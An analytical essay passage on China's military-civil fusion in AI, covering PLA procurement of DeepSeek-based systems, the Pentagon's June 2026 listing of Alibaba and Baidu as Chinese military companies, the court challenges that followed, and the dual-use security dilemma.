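The disclosed AI-related contracts total $535.5 million over two years. That is roughly a thousandth of China's military spending over that period, which runs to several hundred billion dollars a year. The contract total excludes classified awards.

The public records are also unlikely to be typical. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes its requests largely to attract companies outside the traditional defence industry. Most of the requests have small budgets, many give the supplier only three to six months, and none is for a major weapons system. A collection of these requests will therefore contain a higher proportion of newcomers than military procurement as a whole. Contracts for major weapons have usually gone to state-owned companies without open competition, so full records would probably show a larger share of the money going to those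 companies.

Some private firms could also benefit from hidden contracts, since success in a public tender can lead to invitation-only work. A company with two small public awards might have a much larger secret one. But overall, the published figures are more likely to overstate nontraditional vendors' share of the work than to understate it.

Requests are weaker evidence than awards because they show only what a military unit wanted. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests does not give a success rate, because the award records have a gap in early 2023 and nobody has matched the two collections project by project. Probasco and colleagues could not determine how many requests led to a working system.

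A contract award may not lead to a working system either. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company with 266 employees and clearance for classified projects, had won some of the largest known contracts connected with military use of DeepSeek. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from all procurement for a year because it had submitted false documents in a tender. SecurityWeek reports that the PLA similarly suspended a subsidiary of the cybersecurity company Venustech, then extended the suspension to the parent company in April 2026. Sun reads the 100 Trust case as a sign that demand for military AI exceeds what capable firms can supply. One case cannot establish that, but it is a good reason to treat contract counts as a poor measure of capability.

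### DeepSeek in the tenders

Since 2025 the PLA has been asking for systems built on particular commercial models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025) found dozens of procurement documents over about six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. The procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. Sunny Cheung, the Jamestown fellow who analysed the tenders, is not Tai Ming Cheung. A Reuters investigation reprinted in the Taipei Times found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models.

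McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles, for "psychological attack" and, in Anhui Province, for a cyber training range with "intelligent penetration" functions. But experts at an army academy, cited by Jamestown, consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms. Jamestown also reports that V3, another DeepSeek model, sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

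These requests do not show that DeepSeek or Alibaba works for the PLA. Both companies publish models that anyone can download. A contractor can install one on its own servers, adapt it for a military customer and keep the whole payment, without a contract with the developer or even the developer's knowledge. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run research with a DeepSeek model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Once it had the chips and a downloaded copy of Qwen, the laboratory would need nothing further from Alibaba.

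The contracts go to integrators, which assemble models, chips and software into a product. Private integrators won most of the DeepSeek-related contracts that Jamestown found. Sun reasonably argues that when the model is free, the advantage goes to whoever can build a working system fastest, and small firms are quick. According to Jamestown, 100 Trust's defence contracts were all for AI hardware, which runs mainly on Huawei chips. State companies also use DeepSeek. Norinco, an arms maker, unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle in February 2025.

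DeepSeek may still have a direct relationship with the military. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions. Such support would be much more serious than a download of its models, but the tenders are not evidence of it, because they would look the same if DeepSeek had never dealt with the PLA.

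Open models weaken one assumption behind MCF, that the PLA needs a channel into civilian companies to benefit from their best work. McFaul and Bresnick list contracts with nontraditional vendors and the adoption of open models as separate ways the PLA benefits from civilian AI. Adopting open models requires almost no hybridization in Cheung's sense.

### From compulsion to competition

The debate about civilian firms used to be about whether they had any choice in working with the military. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said that Chinese companies must "under penalty of law" share technology with the military. Kania and Laskai responded to this view in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), arguing that Washington was treating a goal as something China had already achieved.

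The procurement records mostly support Kania and Laskai's view. Thousands of organisations competed for AI-related work, and about 2,000 of them won nothing. If the army could order companies to hand over what it wanted, it would have little need to advertise for bids and pay the winners. It pays its suppliers in the public market, though it might still use compulsion in secret programmes.

Their scepticism about the extent of fusion has held up less well, at least for AI. Hundreds of companies with no declared state owner now repeatedly sell AI-related products to the PLA. Cheung's 2022 judgement that hybridization had yet to make a significant impact also predates the CSET data. Kania (2023) settled on a middle position in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, arguing that fusion was unlikely to become truly seamless but was still a "critical enabler" of China's military ambitions.

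Most of the vendors in the CSET study face no American sanctions. Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025) takes this as a sign that China is tricking foreign consumers into funding its army, but McFaul and colleagues did not find this. A small drone company, for example, may escape sanctions simply because American officials don't know about it.

Contracts are also only one form of integration between an army and a civilian economy. In 2025, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, proposed a broader measure based on four channels: research and development, know-how, infrastructure and finance. Award notices cover some paid research but very little of the other three channels. They do not show whether engineers move between civilian and military work, whether the PLA can use civilian computing centres in practice, or whether private investors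 fund defence technology.

The PLA could therefore buy drones and software from several hundred small private companies and still have a low level of integration on Ding's terms, if its laboratories, staff and capital stayed largely separate from the civilian economy. Conversely, a laboratory that shares researchers and computers with a university may never issue a tender. The two approaches would conflict only if someone treated the CSET count of suppliers as a measure of fusion as a whole. McFaul and colleagues avoid this by limiting their conclusions to the notices they collected.

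## The Pentagon's listing of Alibaba and Baidu as Chinese military companies

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon named Alibaba and Baidu as "Chinese military companies", though both barely appear in published research based on the PLA's contract records. The label's legal meaning is much broader than its everyday one, so a company can receive it without ever having sold anything to the PLA.

### The legal test

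Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the US Secretary of Defense to publish a yearly list of Chinese military companies that operate, directly or indirectly, in the United States. The current wording appears in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on a listed biotechnology company. To be listed, a company must provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export, which almost every company does. It must also qualify in one of two ways.

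The first route is a tie to a body named in the statute. A company has such a tie if it is owned or controlled by the body, acts as its agent, or is "affiliated with" it, which Congress defined as being "in close formal or informal association". The named bodies include the PLA, the police, the intelligence ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the defence industry regulator (SASTIND), and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which manages the central government's holdings in state enterprises.

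The second route is to be a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industrial base. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that affiliation with MIIT, SASTIND or the PLA can qualify a company here too, as can location in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone or state assistance that the company knowingly receives through programmes linked to military-industrial planning. The version of the law in force until late 2024 also covered companies that held military production licences or advertised on Chinese military procurement platforms, according to an earlier ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). Those two criteria come much closer to describing an actual army supplier than affiliation with a ministry does.

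Congress has repeatedly widened the test for listing a company. In 1998 it focused mainly on companies that the PLA owned or controlled. It added companies linked to government ministries in 2004 and military-civil fusion contributors in 2021. In December 2024 it made affiliation a qualifying tie under the first route.

### What a listing prohibits

Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing, renewing or extending procurement contracts with listed companies or entities they control. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains that from 30 June 2027 the ban will also cover goods and services that include a listed company's products, with an exception for components. Another law bars the Pentagon from hiring contractors whose lobbyists also work for a listed company. The Departments of Homeland Security and Energy face separate limits on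 contracts and funding.

A listed company may still do business in the United States, and Americans may still buy its shares. That could change, because the president must report to Congress within two years on whether listed companies belong on a separate Treasury list that bans trading in their securities.

Listing harms a company that sells little to the American government mostly by making others wary of doing business with it. Within weeks of WuXi's listing, customers had cancelled contracts and moved work to competitors, although no law yet required them to.

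### The June 2026 update

*Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reports that the new list has 188 entities, up from 134. The additions include Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025 and, according to Fortune (2026), has been seeking its removal. The Pentagon had posted a similar list in February and withdrawn it the same day without explanation. In June it removed ten entities, but only because they did not operate in the United States.

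The Pentagon must now publish a justification for each company it lists. The table gives its reasons for listing five companies with AI or related businesses, as published in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). A "Little Giant" is a smaller company that the Chinese government has recognized as highly innovative.

| Company | Main business | The Pentagon's stated grounds |
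|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | E-commerce, cloud computing, AI | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC; affiliated with MIIT |
| Baidu | Search, AI | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC; affiliated with MIIT |
| CloudWalk | Facial recognition | Indirectly owned by and affiliated with SASAC; "Little Giant" |
| Sugon | Supercomputers | Indirectly affiliated with MIIT, SASAC and the PLA |
| JOUAV | Drones | Directly affiliated with MIIT and the PLA; "Little Giant"; located in a fusion zone |

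The entries for Alibaba and Baidu are identical apart from the name and cite no evidence. Tang (2026) reports in *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD* that, for Unitree, the Pentagon cited state assistance through a designation for innovative smaller companies.

The Pentagon alleges that JOUAV, which won 12 contracts in the Georgetown procurement study, has a tie to the PLA, but it does not allege one for Alibaba or Baidu. Officials may have had no unclassified evidence of such a tie, or they may have relied on the ground that was easiest to prove, since a listing requires only one.

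DeepSeek is not on the list, although its models appear in dozens of Chinese military and police tenders. The Wire China reports that American lawmakers had pushed to include it, and that the Pentagon chose companies largely for their ties to SASAC or MIIT. Military use of a company's products was evidently not the main criterion.

### Replies and lawsuits

Alibaba and Baidu rejected the label. The Chinese embassy accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". On 22 June, China imposed export and procurement restrictions on 56 American entities, which Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes as a likely response to the list.

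Alibaba sued the next day in a federal court in California. It states in its complaint, quoted in Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026), that no member of its board has any military affiliation and that it builds its products for retail, logistics and business computing. The first point is a weak defence, since a company can supply an army without having officers on its board. The second describes the products' intended use, but a cloud service built for retailers can also run military software.

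So far Alibaba has won only on the lobbying restriction. On 26 October a judge ordered the government to stop denying Pentagon contracts to companies that share lobbyists with Alibaba. Before the order, Washington lobbying firms had rushed to drop Alibaba and other Chinese technology companies, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). Baptista and Chen (2026), in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, note that the order did not take Alibaba off the list and that the company is still fighting its listing. Two BYD subsidiaries sued over the same lobbying rule in September.

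### How courts have read the definition

Three rulings in August 2026 went at least partly against the Pentagon, but none established how close a company must be to the Chinese state to count as a military company.

Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, argued that "affiliated with" should mean something like effective control. The company also called it "absurd" that a tie to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology should count more easily than a tie to the military. The government replied that Congress intended this, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Defends DOD's Definition of Affiliation in Designating Chinese Military Companies* (2025). In July 2025 a district judge upheld Hesai's listing on a different ground, that the company belonged to a military-civil fusion enterprise zone.

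The appeals court reversed that decision without ruling on the definition. Judge Garcia (2026) held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. DOD* that the Pentagon must show a company its unclassified evidence and let the company respond before listing it. The court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon repeats the process. Alibaba also complains of an unfair process, so it could win on this point without a court deciding whether it works for the PLA.

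The drone maker DJI got a mixed result in court four days earlier. Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, accepted that DJI was receiving state assistance, because a Chinese planning agency had recognised it as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that brings subsidies and tax breaks. The agency had given 1,636 companies that status. DJI objected that Volkswagen and Nissan also had the status but were not on the list. The court replied that the Pentagon need not investigate every similar company before listing one.

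But the court sent back the finding that DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry, because the Pentagon had redacted its entire explanation. Both parties agreed that contribution was a separate requirement, and the court assumed so without deciding. This question could be decisive for Alibaba and Baidu, because the Pentagon's published entries on them don't explain what they do for the defence industry. The Pentagon must provide that explanation unless affiliation with MIIT automatically makes a company a contributor, in which case it needs to prove only the affiliation.

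The WuXi ruling contains the most detailed review of the evidence. WuXi's shares made up 5.32 per cent of a state-owned aviation group's fund, but the Pentagon had claimed that the fund held 5.32 per cent of WuXi. It had also treated laboratory work for outside drug companies as research partnerships with Chinese universities and a military hospital. The court pointed out that by this reasoning the University of Michigan would be a Chinese military company, and temporarily blocked the listing.

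The judge also doubted that the statute includes "indirect affiliation" at all, though he did not decide the question. Indirect affiliation is one of the two grounds for listing Alibaba and Baidu. The other, affiliation with MIIT, would still stand even if he were right.

### From affiliation to military work

For a company affiliated with a ministry to be working for the military, the ministry must have enough influence to direct the company's technology and must use that influence for military ends, and the technology must reach the PLA. The Pentagon's published grounds cover only the affiliation.

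The PLA has requested Alibaba's downloadable Qwen models, and the government assigned civilian AI platforms to both Alibaba and Baidu in 2017, but neither fact shows that the companies supported the military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military* (2026) reports that American officials had previously claimed they did, and that both companies denied it.

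A contract with one of the companies or its subsidiaries as the seller, or proof that its engineers had adapted a model for a military unit, would be much better evidence. Cloud computing deserves particular attention because a unit that rents computing power from Alibaba depends on the company every day, unlike one that has downloaded Qwen. The Pentagon's files may contain some such evidence. It submitted its record on Alibaba to the court on 30 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. The WuXi case is a reason not to assume that the record is sound. In that case, the Pentagon's one-sentence justification was based on an internal report of more than 20 pages, and the court found that the report misdescribed its own sources.

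The Pentagon's defenders can fairly answer that proof of current contracts is the wrong test. The most sensitive contracts are secret. Armies can adapt AI developed for shoppers or drivers with modest changes, and the party has shown that it can discipline the largest private companies, so the absence of a contract today is weak evidence of what a company would do in a crisis. MIIT is also more than a civilian regulator, since it housed the highest office dedicated to fusion before 2017. The main legal effect of a listing is that the Pentagon stops buying from the company, and a government can reasonably do that on weaker evidence than it would need to punish the company.

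Critics can answer that this test is too broad. MIIT oversees technology and industrial policy, so any large Chinese technology company probably deals with it regularly. If "close informal association" covers those dealings, companies that work for the PLA and companies that avoid it will both qualify, and a listing will be almost no help in telling them apart. A test that broad also weakens the incentive to stay out of defence work, because a company that turns the PLA down can be listed anyway.

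The published grounds for the listing are evidence that Alibaba and Baidu are close to the Chinese state, which few people doubted. They give the Pentagon good reason to be cautious in its own purchasing, but they are weak support for the claim, common in headlines about the list, that the two companies are aiding China's military.

### Why a rival fears civilian progress

In international relations, a "security dilemma" arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, applies the idea to technologies with both civilian and military uses. The dilemma is worse when "distinguishability" is low, meaning outsiders cannot easily tell the civilian uses from the military ones. They then have to treat a rival's commercial progress as possible military progress and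 respond to it.

Earlier work attributed the problem mainly to the technology. Kot adds that it also stems from a country's political economy, specifically how subordinate private companies are to the state and how integrated the civilian and military industrial bases are. These two factors closely match the two forms of hybridization Cheung describes, public with private and civilian with military. Kot examines how such mixing affects the fears of other states, rather than what it does for China's own capabilities, which is Cheung's subject.

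Kot's evidence is the history of American export controls. Since the 1990s, Washington's policy had been to allow dual-use exports to civilian customers in China and refuse those that would significantly help the military. That policy works only if officials can tell civilian customers from military ones. As officials lost confidence that they could, they moved towards restrictions on the whole country, including the October 2022 controls on advanced chips. The grounds for listing a company under Section 1260H have broadened in a similar way, from ownership by the PLA to informal association with a ministry.

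Kot acknowledges that one case cannot establish the theory. Causation could also run the other way, since officials who already see China as a threat may be quicker to conclude that its companies are indistinguishable from its army. The chip controls would probably have come in some form anyway, because advanced computing is so useful for weapons design.

Still, the argument explains how MCF could provoke a strong American reaction even though, in Cheung's judgement, it had not yet had much effect in China. Foreign governments respond to what they think Chinese companies could be made to do, and Beijing spent several years advertising its plans to merge the civilian and military sectors. Censoring the term in 2019 did not undo this, and it left outsiders with less information about which companies do defence work. That also makes it harder for a company that does none to prove it.
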